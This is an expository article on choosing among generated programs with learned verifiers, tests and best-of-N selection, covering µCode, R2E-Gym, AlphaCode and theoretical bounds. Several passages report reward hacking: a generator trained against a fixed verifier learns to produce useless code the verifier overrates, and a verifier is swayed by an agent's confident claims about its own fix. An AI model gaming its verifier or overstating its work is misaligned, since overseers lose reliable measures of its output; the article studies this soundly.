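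Gao and colleagues used another model's scores as the ground truth in their experiment. Programs allow a cleaner test because running them shows whether they work. Reddy and Karmakar built a tiny language with six operations, such as adding 1, doubling and squaring. Each task has a hidden program of four operations, and a candidate's quality is the share of eight input-output examples that it gets right.

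The experiment compared two ways of selecting a candidate. One runs every program on the eight examples. The other uses a deliberately shallow verifier, a linear formula based on program length and on how often each operation and each pair of neighbouring operations occurs. The verifier was fitted separately for each task to 1,000 programs with known results.

A single random candidate scored 0.079 on average over 60 tasks. With selection by execution, quality rose steadily to 0.83 at 2,048 candidates. With the shallow verifier, quality peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, even though the verifier's own score kept rising. A score of 0.10 is still slightly better than a random candidate's, so Reddy and Karmakar go too far in describing this as pressure that "inverts" the verifier.

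The experiment shows that a fall can happen with real programs, but it shows little about how likely one is in practice. There are fewer than 50,000 possible programs, no language model wrote the candidates, and the verifier is far cruder than one built from a language model. The comparison also favours execution because the same examples are used for selection and grading, which in µCode's terms means the selector had access to the private tests.

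The sharp drop disappeared in a larger replication by the same researchers, which used ten operations, about ten billion possible programs and 16 examples per task. The shallow verifier levelled off, scoring 0.191 with 256 candidates and 0.184 with 4,096, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had predicted a collapse before running the experiment and reported that the prediction failed. A stronger verifier, built from decision trees and 359 features of each program, kept improving up to 4,096 candidates, with its score rising from 0.056 to 0.357.

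The replication also tested the Gaussian formula. The shallow verifier's scores had a correlation of about 0.50 with true quality, so the formula predicted that choosing among 4,096 candidates by those scores would achieve half the quality of choosing by execution. The actual figure was about 32%. The formula predicted too high a quality on 76% of the tasks, which suggests that the verifier's errors were larger among high-scoring programs than Gaussian noise would make them.

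Reddy and Karmakar then tested ordinary Python. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote programs for MBPP and HumanEval problems, and two language models scored them without running them. With Haiku as the judge, the chosen program on MBPP achieved 83.5% of the best available quality with two candidates but only 72.9% with 32. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the figure fell from 85.5% to 82.1%, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.

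These percentages can fall even while the chosen programs get better, because the best program in the pool also improves as N grows. The experiment therefore shows the chosen programs falling further behind the best available, but not necessarily getting worse. It covers only the problems on which some of Haiku's programs did better than others, 60 from MBPP and 18 from HumanEval.

The judge badly overestimated some programs that were not written to deceive it. On 13% of those problems, the pool contained a program that passed at most a fifth of the tests but that Haiku scored at 0.8 or higher. When a model was instructed to write subtly wrong code, it mostly wrote correct code, so that experiment revealed little about deliberate deception.

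Training a generator on a fixed verifier's scores can do much more damage than best-of-N, because the generator learns to write programs that the verifier overrates, rather than producing them only occasionally. Reddy and Karmakar used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MBPP, with a simple verifier based on surface features of the code. The verifier's average score rose from 0.44 to 0.62. The average score from running the tests peaked at 0.62 and then fell to 0.06, when the model was writing useless fragments of about 17 tokens.

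Running a small share of the programs prevented most of this. A second training run updated the verifier every 25 steps with test results for 10% of the recent programs, and its final test result was 0.40. Rewarding the generator directly for test results gave 0.46. Updating the verifier with a language model's guesses instead of real test results gave 0.29. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact differences may not replicate, but the gap between 0.06 and 0.40 is very large.

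### Which bugs get high scores

Orlanski and colleagues examined the mistakes of a verifier built from a language model. The verifier ranked 128 programs per problem, with rank 1 for the highest score, and the researchers looked up the ranks of the programs that various filters would remove. Programs with syntax errors had an average rank of 97, so the verifier already placed most of them low. Programs that failed tests ranked higher, at 65 on average.

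Orlanski and colleagues conclude that the failing programs were 31 ranks too high. However, that figure compares two groups of wrong programs, and the failing programs' average rank of 65 is almost exactly the middle of the list. On CodeContests, ten tests remove 90% to 97% of the candidates, so even a verifier that put every surviving program first would give the failing ones an average rank of only about 66 to 71. The averages show that the verifier is better at spotting syntax errors than runtime failures, but not how many wrong programs reach the top, which is what matters for best-of-N.

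Orlanski and colleagues looked at programs that the verifier ranked in its top 16 but that failed the first test. Three patterns were 20 to 46 times more common in these programs than in correct ones: loops of the form `while len(x)`, arithmetic on very large integers, and calls to `.remove()` on a list while looping over it.

The figures of 20 to 46 do not mean that the verifier favours these patterns. Something that usually breaks a program will be rare among correct programs and more common among wrong ones, whatever the verifier does. A fairer check is whether a pattern is more common in the top 16 than among all the programs for the same problems. On CodeContests, the rates are similar:

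| Pattern | All programs | Verifier's top 16 |
|---|---|---|
| `sorted()` without a key | 4.8% | 2.5% |
| `/` instead of `//` | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| `.remove()` inside a loop | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| Arithmetic on large numbers | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| `while len()` | 0.7% | 0.8% |

These patterns seem to have little effect on the verifier's ranking, and the bugs appear near the top at about their usual rate. Only `.remove()` is noticeably more common there, and it is rare in both columns.

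The `.remove()` bug is easy to overlook. This loop is meant to delete every zero from a list:

```
for x in items:
    if x == 0:
        items.remove(x)
```

A Python `for` loop tracks its position in a list by index. When the loop deletes an item, the later items move back one place, and the loop skips the next one. A loop meant to remove every zero therefore turns `[0, 0, 1]` into `[0, 1]`. A test with only one zero would pass, but a test with two zeros in a row would expose the fault.

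The division bug is the same as in the first pile-splitting candidate, `n/2`. Orlanski and colleagues also mention `int(x/2)`, which can differ from `x//2` when x is negative or huge. For −3, `int(x/2)` gives −1 and `x//2` gives −2. Piles are never negative, so the handling of negatives wouldn't matter in that task, but it could in another.

Their explanation is that these bugs barely change the text of a program. `/` and `//` differ by one character, so a verifier that takes only the text as input gives both versions similar scores, even though they give different results when run on an odd number. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly, for example by changing one character in a correct program and measuring the change in its score. Using a few tests to remove such programs before ranking does raise accuracy.

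### Whether a different selection rule would do better

If the highest score is unreliable, choosing the program that has it may not be the best use of the scores. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses this for a single task. It assumes that the verifier is accurate on the generator's typical output, with a root-mean-square error of ε, but that nothing else is known about where it errs.

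Best-of-N can make an output up to N times as likely as it is in a single draw. An error on a very rare output hardly affects ε, but it can matter a lot once N is large. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is a wrong program that gets the highest possible score. It turns up in 1% of pools of 100 and in 63% of pools of 10,000. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues prove that the expected reward of best-of-N falls short of a good comparison policy by at most

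C/N + √N × ε.

C measures how far the comparison policy departs from the generator's usual outputs. The first term shrinks with N because a larger pool is more likely to contain good outputs. The second grows because a larger pool also contains more outputs that the verifier scores too high.

With the best choice of N, the shortfall is on the order of ε^(2/3), whereas the smallest shortfall any method can guarantee is on the order of ε. For ε = 0.01, again ignoring constants, the two shortfalls are 0.046 and 0.01. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-N falls short by this much whatever the value of N.

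Their alternative is a "pessimistic" rule. It gives each candidate the weight

w = max(0, (score − λ)/β),

where β sets the degree of caution and λ is chosen so that the weights average 1. It then draws an output at random, with probability proportional to its weight. Take four equally likely outputs with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, and let β = 0.1. Then λ is 0.6, the weights are 3, 1, 0 and 0, and the rule returns the first output 75% of the time and the second 25%.

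The weights have a maximum because the scores do, so a mistaken top score can raise a rare output's probability by at most a fixed factor, however many candidates the rule samples. With β tuned, the rule achieves the best possible order of ε, and its guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows. In experiments on GSM8K, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while the pessimistic rule's accuracy held steady.

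Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N. Block co-wrote both papers. Sriraman and Block measure success by *win rate*, the probability that the chosen output is better than a fresh sample from the generator, with ties counting as half. They measure the verifier's error by how often it orders two typical outputs incorrectly. Under these definitions, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Sriraman and Block add that, in Huang and colleagues' experiments, tuned best-of-N mostly gave better results than the pessimistic rule or needed fewer samples.

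Both results can be true because one concerns win rate and the other expected reward. Suppose a generator's outputs have rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, except that one in 1,000 has a reward of 100. A selector that always finds an output with a reward of 0.99 has a win rate of about 99%. One that always finds the rare output has a win rate of almost 100%, but its expected reward is about a hundred times higher. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, the cases where best-of-N does badly depend on rare outputs with high rewards, which have little effect on the win rate.

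For programs that are either correct or wrong, the two measures of success agree. If a selector returns a correct program with probability s, and a single sample is correct with probability p, then

win rate = 1/2 + (s − p)/2.

Huang and colleagues also prove a result more favorable to best-of-N. It achieves the best possible order of ε, up to a logarithmic factor, when no output is more than a fixed number of times as likely under the comparison policy as under the generator. A natural comparison policy is the generator restricted to its correct programs, which makes each of them exactly 1/p times as likely, where p is the probability that a sampled program is correct. The right N is then on the order of 1/p × ln(1/ε), which is enough to make a correct candidate very likely without drawing many times more samples than that requires.

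The win-rate theorem guarantees less in this case when the verifier gives finely graded scores. Two correct programs, or two wrong ones, tie in true quality, but their scores almost never tie, and Sriraman and Block's measure counts each such pair as half an error. With p = 0.2, two random programs are both correct or both wrong 68% of the time. The measured error is then at least 0.34 even for a verifier that ranks every correct program above every wrong one, and the theorem guarantees almost nothing when the error is that large.

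Both papers find that best-of-N can get worse when N is too large. Sriraman and Block propose a simple variant whose guarantee, like that of the pessimistic rule, doesn't weaken as N grows. It takes the highest-scoring 1/M of the candidates and returns one of them at random. In the three-bin example, best-of-N peaked at 69% and then fell to 20%. With M = 5, the variant would approach 77% as N grew, because it would choose from the middle and high bins together. However, M needs tuning, because a large M would bring the problem back. With M = 100, the variant would choose only from the unreliable high bin.

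## Combining test results with the learned score

Tests and learned verifiers make different mistakes. A test checks what a program actually does, but only on one input, while a verifier's prediction also covers untested inputs. The best way to combine them depends mainly on how reliable the tests are.

### Filtering, breaking ties and adding

The simplest method filters by tests and then ranks the survivors:

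1. Run every candidate on the public tests.
2. Discard every candidate that fails any of them.
3. Score the remaining candidates with the learned verifier and return the one with the highest score.

Orlanski and colleagues call this *staged verification*. A program that fails a test is eliminated regardless of its verifier score, and the verifier alone chooses among the programs that pass. The method also needs a fallback, such as ranking the whole pool, for tasks where every candidate fails.

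In the pile-splitting task, suppose the verifier gives `n/2` a score of 0.92, `int(n/2)` 0.90 and `n//2` 0.85. Without tests, the system would return `n/2`. A test with n = 5, where the correct answer is 2, filters out `n/2` because it returns 2.5. The other two programs both return 2, so the system chooses the one with the higher score, `int(n/2)`, which fails only for huge piles.

Another method ranks the candidates by the number of tests they pass and uses the learned score to break ties. If any candidate passes every test, this gives the same result as filtering, because the candidates tied for first place are the ones filtering would keep. If every candidate fails at least one test, filtering leaves nothing to rank, but counting still puts a program that passes nine tests out of ten ahead of one that passes two. This is useful when a language model wrote the tests, since one mistaken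 test could cause filtering to eliminate every correct program.

CodeMonkeys, a system for repairing software, uses a variant of this method. According to the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, it keeps the three edits that pass the most model-written tests. A language model then chooses among the three and can write more tests to tell them apart.

A system can also add the two kinds of evidence:

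total = learned score + w × number of tests passed.

The weight w can change which program is chosen. Suppose program A passes eight of ten tests and scores 0.9, while program B passes nine and scores 0.3. With w = 1, the totals are 8.9 and 9.3, so B is chosen. With w = 0.1, they are 1.7 and 1.2, so A is chosen. If the learned score lies between 0 and 1, setting w = 1 means the score only breaks ties, because no difference in score can make up for one test.

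Bayes' rule shows how much a test should count. Suppose that correct programs pass a model-written test 90% of the time and wrong programs pass it 30% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 0.9/0.3 = 3, and a failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.7 = 1/7, so the odds after a pass are 21 times the odds after a failure. If the verifier is well calibrated, scores of 0.9 and 0.3 mean odds of 9 to 1 and 3 to 7, which also differ by a factor of 21. A program that fails the test and scores 0.9 is therefore as likely to be correct as one that passes and scores 0.3.

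If correct programs always passed the test, a failure would multiply the odds by zero, and the program would be rejected whatever its score. Filtering is therefore the right rule for tests that are never wrong, while a weighted sum makes better use of tests that sometimes are. The calculation assumes that the score and the test result are independent among correct programs, and also among wrong ones. The results of several tests often violate the same assumption. In the pile-splitting task, a program that passes with n = 5 will also pass with n = 7, so the second test adds no information.

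### AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2

AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests, chose among sampled programs without a learned verifier. It generated up to a million programs per problem and discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement. It then grouped the rest by behaviour and submitted up to ten, starting with one from the largest group.

AlphaCode 2 added a learned scoring model. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023), the public tests removed about 95% of the samples, leaving an average of 50,000 programs per problem. A separate model then wrote new test inputs, and the system grouped programs that gave the same outputs on them and kept the ten largest groups. A Gemini Pro model, fine-tuned to estimate correctness from 0 to 1, picked the highest-scoring program from each group for submission.

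The new inputs did not need known answers, because the system used them only to check whether programs behaved differently. In the pile-splitting task, unless one of the inputs was huge, `int(n/2)` and `n//2` would fall into the same group and the verifier would have to choose between them. With a huge input, they would form separate groups and the system could submit both. That works in a contest that allows ten attempts, but a user who wants a single program still needs a way to choose.

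AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 contest problems, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode. It also had a much stronger generator, and Google DeepMind reports no result without the verifier, so the verifier's share of the improvement is unknown.

### How much the tests contribute

Orlanski and colleagues compared choosing programs with tests, with a verifier, and with both. The generator had 7 billion parameters and the verifier had 1.5 billion. Each method chose one program from a pool of 64. Majority voting returned the most common program, counting two programs as the same only if their text was identical after automatic formatting.

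| Selection method | CodeContests | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 2.55% | 84.21% | 66.36% |
| Verifier | 6.34% | 81.37% | 69.70% |
| One test, then majority voting | 15.72% | 87.62% | 76.07% |
| One test, then verifier | 16.86% | 85.98% | 77.04% |
| Ten tests, then majority voting | 17.12% | 92.46% | 86.06% |
| Ten tests, then verifier | 18.06% | 90.05% | 86.57% |
| All tests | 20.69% | 95.97% | 90.04% |

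The last row equals coverage, because running all the tests finds a correct program whenever the pool contains one. On CodeContests, the verifier alone therefore picked a correct program in 31% of the cases where the pool contained one. With ten tests, majority voting did so in 83% of these cases and the verifier in 87%.

Adding ten tests and the verifier to majority voting gains 15.5 percentage points on CodeContests, and the tests account for at least three quarters of that gain in either order. If the tests come first, they add 14.6 points and the verifier adds 0.9. If the verifier comes first, it adds 3.8 points and the tests add 11.7. Most of the tests' contribution comes from the first test, since the next nine improve majority voting by only 1.4 points.

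The verifier's gain of 0.9 points is small, but it is about a quarter of the gain still possible after ten tests. Its accuracy varied little across six training runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 17.67% to 18.45%, which excludes the 17.12% for majority voting. But the interval does not include uncertainty from the choice of problems. The benchmark has 165 problems, so 0.9 points is about one and a half problems.

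Results for other generators are similar. With a 14-billion-parameter generator, accuracy on CodeContests was 12.86% for the verifier alone, 25.83% for ten tests and majority voting, and 28.10% for ten tests and the verifier. Replacing majority voting with the verifier thus added 2.3 points, the largest such gain among the five generators. With a 1.5-billion-parameter generator, it added only 0.02 points.

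This experiment favours the tests because the filter's ten tests come from the same set used to judge the final program. A program that the full set would accept can fail the filter only by exceeding the filter's three-second time limit. Tests from a task description or a language model could reject such a program for other reasons.

On HumanEval, the verifier did worse than majority voting after ten tests, scoring 90.05% against 92.46%, a difference of about four problems out of 164. One likely reason is that HumanEval asks for short functions, which a generator often writes in exactly the same way. The 128 programs sampled for each problem included about 101 different ones on HumanEval, 119 on MBPP and 127 on CodeContests. Counting copies is almost useless when nearly every program is unique, so on CodeContests majority voting was little better than choosing at random among the programs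 that passed the tests.

Training also mattered. The verifier was trained on CodeContests and GSM8K problems, but not on HumanEval. Programs repeated even more often on GSM8K than on HumanEval, with only 87 different ones per problem, yet the verifier still beat majority voting on GSM8K by 87.05% to 83.28%. HumanEval had both frequent repeats and unfamiliar problems. These results cover only four benchmarks, but they are a reason to compare a verifier with majority voting on the tasks it will be used for.

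An earlier comparison also found that filtering was much more useful than a learned score. In *DOCE*, Li, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had CodeLlama-7B-Instruct write 50 programs per HumanEval+ problem. A randomly chosen program was correct 30.2% of the time. Choosing with CodeScore, a general-purpose model trained to predict whether code runs correctly, also gave 30.2%. Filtering by a few example tests gave 59.7%, and using CodeScore to rank the programs that passed raised this only to 61.0%.

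Li and colleagues improved accuracy far more by running the surviving programs on additional inputs and choosing the one whose outputs agreed most often with those of the others. This raised accuracy to 70.1%, with coverage at 76.2%. The additional inputs came from the tests used for grading, which gave this method an advantage, although the method did not use the correct outputs. CodeScore is also a weak example of a learned verifier, since it was not trained on programs from this generator. Still, the result shows that a filter can leave plenty of room for better ranking, even when the learned score cannot provide it.

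### The R2E-Gym design

Tests are harder to use when repairing real software, because the tests that would show whether a bug is gone usually don't exist yet. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes such tests and combines them with a learned verifier. (This Jain is not the Jain of µCode.) The system's generator is a 32-billion-parameter agent that solves 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt at each problem. Three other components help choose among its patches.

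The *test-writing agent* is another 32-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on 2,203 records of Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing tests. It explores the project, looks at the existing tests, runs code, and produces a script with ten tests. These tests are meant to fail on the original code, pass once the bug is fixed, and cover varied inputs and unusual cases.

The *regression filter* uses the project's existing regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that worked before. It keeps the patches with the best result in the pool, even if that result isn't perfect.

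The *execution-free verifier* is a 14-billion-parameter model that runs no code itself. It reads the bug report, the record of the agent's work and the final patch, then outputs YES or NO. It uses the same score formula as SWE-RM. It was trained on 5,700 records, half of them from successful attempts.

For a patch k, write V for the verifier's score and T for its test score. T is the number of generated tests that the patch passes if it has the best regression result, and 0 otherwise. The final score is

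H = V + T if V is among the n highest verifier scores, and H = −∞ otherwise.

The system returns the patch with the highest H. In effect, the verifier first removes the lowest-scoring patches, the regression filter removes more, and the generated tests rank the rest. V is between 0 and 1 and T is a whole number, so V only breaks ties in T. Among patches in the top n with the best regression result, one that passes eight generated tests and scores 0.10 beats one that passes seven and scores 0.95, by 8.10 to 7.95.

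If the generated tests are so bad that no patch passes any of them, T is 0 for every patch, and the formula can select the patch with the highest verifier score even if it fails the regression tests. A system that deletes patches when they fail the regression tests avoids this.

Jain, Singh and colleagues sampled 26 attempts for each of the 500 tasks:

| Selection method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
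| One attempt, no selection | 34.4% |
| Verifier alone | 42.8% |
| Regression filter and generated tests | 43.7% |
| Verifier and regression filter | 47.4% |
| Verifier, regression filter and tests from Agentless | 48.8% |
| Full system without the top-n step | 49.8% |
| Full system | 51.0% |
| Coverage | 64.4% |

The verifier and the tests each levelled off at around 43% as the number of attempts grew. Compared with a single attempt, the verifier alone gained 8.4 points and the tests alone gained 9.3. Together they gained 16.6, almost the sum of the two, so each seems to have corrected errors that the other missed. On CodeContests, by contrast, the verifier added less than a point once there were ten reliable tests.

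Existing tests provided more than half of the improvement over the verifier alone. The regression filter added about 4.5 points, and the generated tests added another 3.6. Having an agent write the tests also helped. Replacing the agent's tests with those from Agentless, an earlier repair system in which a model writes tests without exploring the project, lowered the result by 2.2 points, or 11 tasks. The top-n step accounts for only six tasks, so its benefit is less certain.

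Writing more tests could be more useful than writing more patches. Increasing repair attempts from 16 to 21 raised accuracy from 47.6% to 48.4%, while adding five runs of the test-writing agent instead raised it to 49.3%. On 13.4% of all tasks, the full system chose an incorrect patch although a correct one was available. On another 35.6%, none of the 26 attempts was correct.

### Why neither kind of evidence was enough

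Jain, Singh and colleagues found that, for most problems, less than 20% of the generated tests were *distinguishing*, meaning that they separated good patches from bad ones. Many tests passed even on the original code, so they did not reproduce the bug. Many others failed even with the correct fix, mostly because the test code had errors. A test that every patch passes, or that every patch fails, can't affect the ranking.

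The 20% figure understates how useful the tests are because the definition is strict. By the paper's formula, a test is distinguishing only if at least one correct patch passes and every incorrect patch fails, or the reverse. If a pool has one correct patch and fifteen incorrect ones, a test that only the correct patch and one incorrect patch pass would not count, although it would eliminate the other fourteen. The figure does show that a single test is seldom enough to identify a correct patch. If the remaining incorrect patch also passes the other tests, the verifier has to choose between it and the correct one.

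The researchers call a test *toxic* if some incorrect patch passes it and every correct patch fails it. Toxic tests were rare overall but made up as much as 10% of the tests for some problems. They can make an incorrect patch rank above a correct one, which is probably why it helped to have the verifier remove unpromising patches first.

The verifier had a different weakness. Jain, Singh and colleagues argue that it relied too much on style and on what the agent wrote about its own work. They trained versions of the verifier on different parts of the record:

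| Verifier's input | Accuracy of its verdicts | Tasks solved, 26 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full record | 71.82% | 42.8% |
| Record without the agent's reasoning | 68.77% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.01% | 37.6% |

Whether a patch is correct depends only on the patch, yet hiding the rest of the record lowered performance by 5.2 points. The researchers take this as evidence that the verifier used the agent's remarks as a shortcut. But the record also contains useful evidence, such as the output of programs the agent ran. Removing only the agent's reasoning lowered performance by just 1.4 points, or seven tasks. Most of the full record's benefit therefore came from something other than the agent's opinion of its work, and the reasoning helped slightly more than it hurt.

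More direct evidence comes from a case in which the verifier judged a failed fix to SymPy, a mathematics library, to be correct. The researchers looked for the passages that received the most *attention*, the weight a language model gives to each part of its input. In the top two, the agent announced that it had reproduced the issue and that its fix worked. This fits the explanation, but attention is an imperfect guide to what caused an answer. A better test would be to rewrite the confident remarks in failed attempts and measure the change in score.

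The two weaknesses help explain why the combination worked. An agent's confident summary can raise the verifier's score, but it does not affect whether the patch passes a test. When several patches pass the same tests, the verifier's score can still separate them.

Even with a test filter, a larger pool of candidates can lower accuracy. *Trae Achieves #1 on SWE-bench Verified* (Gao and Tian, 2025) describes a ByteDance repair system that removed patches that failed regression tests and then used OpenAI's o1 model to choose among the rest. Accuracy peaked with five or six candidates, and with eight or nine it was lower than with three or four, even though coverage kept rising. The selector was a general language model with instructions, not a trained verifier, so the decline may have a different cause from the overoptimisation of a learned score.

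ByteDance responded by redesigning the selector. It now first looks for patches that are identical apart from comments and formatting, and checks the most common one by inspecting and running code. If that check is inconclusive, the system removes duplicates and has several copies of the selector vote. The complete system solved 70.6% of SWE-bench Verified, using patches from three models whose single attempts solved between 52.4% and 62.6%. Gao and Tian also point out that a correct patch may fail a regression test, because some old tests need to change along with the code. If no patch passes, their system keeps them all.

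### Use by AI companies

Anthropic's September 2025 announcement, *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, reports that the model scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over ten trials, and 82.0% in a "high compute" version that used the same combination of tests and a learned score. That version made several attempts in parallel, discarded patches that broke the project's visible regression tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest, without using the hidden tests.

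Anthropic did not say how many attempts it made or how well either step worked alone, so we can't tell how much of the 4.8-point gain came from the tests and how much from the scoring model. An earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, went from 62.3% to 70.3% with multiple attempts, according to R2E-Gym. In both cases, the extra attempts and selection eliminated about 21% of the failures. Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* describes a simpler system that used majority voting. The company decided not to develop it further because of the cost.

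Anthropic's main results in 2026 no longer depend on this kind of selection. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.8% of SWE-bench Verified and Claude Mythos Preview solved 93.9%, according to *Claude Opus 4.6*, an online summary of the company's evaluations. A companion page, *SWE-bench*, says the Mythos Preview results are averages over five trials with default sampling. These averages measure how often a single attempt succeeds, so they involve no filter or scoring model. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, which tracks the scores Anthropic published up to February 2026, also leaves out results from parallel sampling.

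This change in reporting may reflect how good single attempts have become. With a single-attempt score of 93.9%, even a perfect selector could add only 6.1 points. Companies may still be using test filters and scoring models in their products or research.

OpenAI has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. Its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* recommends SWE-bench Pro until OpenAI has new benchmarks free of contaminated tasks (those whose solutions may have appeared in training data). SWE-bench Pro leaves somewhat more room for selection to help, but that room is shrinking quickly. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best models' scores on the benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

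## Repeating the search until the tests pass

Filtering a fixed pool can't produce a correct program if the pool doesn't contain one. When a program fails a test, the system can instead give the generator feedback on the failure and sample new programs. µCode does this in a loop that Jain and colleagues call multi-turn best-of-N.

### The search loop

With N candidates per turn and a limit of T turns, the printed algorithm runs as follows:

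1. Start with a prompt that contains only the task.
2. Sample N programs from the generator.
3. Score them with the learned verifier and choose the one with the highest score.
4. Run the chosen program on the public tests.
5. If it passes, or if this is turn T, stop and return it.
6. Otherwise, add the program and its execution feedback to the prompt and go back to step 2.

µCode generates five candidates per turn for up to three turns, so a search produces at most 15 programs. The total stays small because the search continues from only one chosen program each turn. If the generator instead produced five successors to every program, three turns would yield 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 programs.

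Each task has one public test, which is an example from the task description in HumanEval and one of the official tests in MBPP. The only feedback is Python's error message. In the example Jain and colleagues print, the message includes the failed test, with its input and expected output, but not what the program returned.

Here are two turns on the pile-splitting task, with three candidates per turn and invented scores. The public test uses n = 7, for which the correct answer is 3.

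| Turn | Candidate | Verifier's score | Public test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `n/2` | 0.92 | returns 3.5, fails |
| 1 | `round(n/2)` | 0.88 | not run |
| 1 | `n//2` | 0.85 | not run |
| 2 | `int(n/2)` | 0.90 | returns 3, passes |
| 2 | `round(n/2)` | 0.88 | not run |
| 2 | `n//2` | 0.85 | not run |

In turn 1, the verifier scores `n/2` highest, but it fails the tests. The loop adds this program and the error message to the prompt, and the generator writes three more programs. The verifier now scores `int(n/2)` highest, and it passes, so the search stops with one turn unused. That answer still fails for huge piles, but a single round of best-of-N would have returned `n/2`.

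Before the turn limit, the search ends only when a program passes the public tests, however highly the verifier scores it. This is why Jain and colleagues describe the loop as "mitigating potential errors" by the verifier. When the verifier overrates a faulty program, the search loses only a turn if the public tests catch the fault, but it returns the faulty program if they miss it, as with `int(n/2)`.

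The exception is at the turn limit, when the loop returns its last choice even if that program has just failed the public tests. The final check includes those tests, so such an answer always counts as wrong. In practice, a system could instead tell the user that it found no working program.

A detected mistake can also waste more than one turn. The verifier doesn't receive the feedback, so it gives the same program the same score every time. If the generator had written `n/2` again in turn 2, the verifier would have scored it 0.92 again and the loop would have chosen it. Deleting programs that have already failed would prevent this, but the printed algorithm has no such step.

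### Choosing with the verifier, the tests or both

The printed algorithm runs only the chosen program, but in the experiments, the selectors that use public tests run all N candidates in every turn before choosing. This would have ended the pile-splitting search in turn 1, because `n//2` was the only program in that turn that passes for n = 7, so the system would have returned it.

Jain and colleagues compared four selectors on 500 MBPP problems and the 164 HumanEval problems, with five candidates per turn and three turns. "Both" means that the public test comes first and the verifier breaks ties. These are the results for the µCode generators, in per cent:

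| Selector | 1B, MBPP | 1B, HumanEval | 8B, MBPP | 8B, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.9 | 31.5 | 60.5 | 59.1 |
| Learned verifier | 45.1 | 35.4 | 64.3 | 60.4 |
| Public test | 49.8 | 39.0 | 68.7 | 59.1 |
| Both | 50.7 | 41.7 | 68.8 | 62.2 |

The learned-verifier row is the closest to the printed algorithm. For the 1-billion-parameter generator, one public test improved the score more than the verifier did on both benchmarks. On MBPP, the test alone gained 11.9 points over random choice. Adding the verifier to the test gained another 0.9 points on MBPP and 2.7 on HumanEval, which is four or five problems on each.

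The order partly changes with the 8-billion-parameter generator. On MBPP, the verifier added almost nothing to the test. On HumanEval, the test alone did no better than random choice, and the verifier alone did slightly better. Using both gained 3.1 points, or five problems. The verifier also beat the public test on HumanEval for the other two 8-billion-parameter generators, by 0.8 and 2.8 points. These three HumanEval results come from the same 164 problems, so they are not independent.

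A likely reason is that a test can't separate candidates that all pass it, and a good generator usually gets the example in the task description right. In an extreme case from the 2026 paper *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, a Qwen model's first answer passed the visible test on all 15 HumanEval tasks, so the loop stopped after one call on each task and never used the feedback.

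Random choice is a fairly weak baseline because the programs are sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which adds variety but also produces some poor programs. The runs with a single program per turn instead used *greedy decoding*, which takes the most probable token at each step. On HumanEval, the small µCode generator scored the same with greedy decoding as when the verifier alone chose among five samples. On MBPP, the verifier's choice scored 7.2 points higher than greedy decoding.

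The verifier can help in two ways after the tests have run. If several candidates pass, it may reject one that would fail the private tests. If all of them fail, it chooses which failed program to give the generator next, and Jain and colleagues expect a better failed program to produce more useful feedback. The table doesn't show how much each contributes.

They also varied N from 1 to 11 with the small generator. On MBPP the gains faded from about N = 5, and on HumanEval accuracy dipped beyond N = 7. The dip could be overoptimisation, but HumanEval has only 164 problems, so it could also be chance.

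### What the recoverability theorem bounds

One-step recoverability, the property behind µCode's training, has an exact form. Let s be the task x together with all the earlier programs and feedback, and let r(x, y) be 1 if program y is correct and 0 if not. The *advantage* of writing y is its reward compared with that of the best program:

A*(s, y) = r(x, y) − max r(x, y′), where the maximum is over all programs y′.

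If a correct program exists, the advantage is 0 for correct programs and −1 for wrong ones. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the earlier attempts in s, so a wrong program loses at most 1 whatever those attempts were. In a task where an early mistake ruins everything that follows, a single mistake could lose up to T.

(The printed definition only requires A* ≤ 1. That is true of every task, because no choice can beat the best one. The proof uses the stronger condition that the size of A* is at most 1.)

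The theorem compares the trained generator π with the expert π* that it imitates. Write J for the expected total reward over T turns. After enough rounds of training, at least one of the resulting generators satisfies

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ O(T(ε + γ)).

Here ε is the imitation error that remains even for the best generator the model could become, and γ is the average regret, the extra error from learning over a limited number of rounds. The proof has three steps:

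1. The gap in reward equals the sum, over the T turns, of the advantage that the generator gives up by departing from the expert. This is the performance difference lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning.
2. Since no advantage is larger than 1 in size, the loss in each turn is at most the difference between the two sets of probabilities for the next program.
3. A known result about imitation learning (DAgger) says that this difference averages at most ε + γ for at least one generator from the training rounds.

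Summing over the turns gives a factor of T, whereas without recoverability the factor can be T². Ignoring constants and regret, an ε of 0.02 gives a bound of 0.06 for three turns with recoverability and 0.18 without it. For ten turns the bounds are 0.2 and 2, and a bound of 2 is useless because the total reward in a search can't exceed 1.

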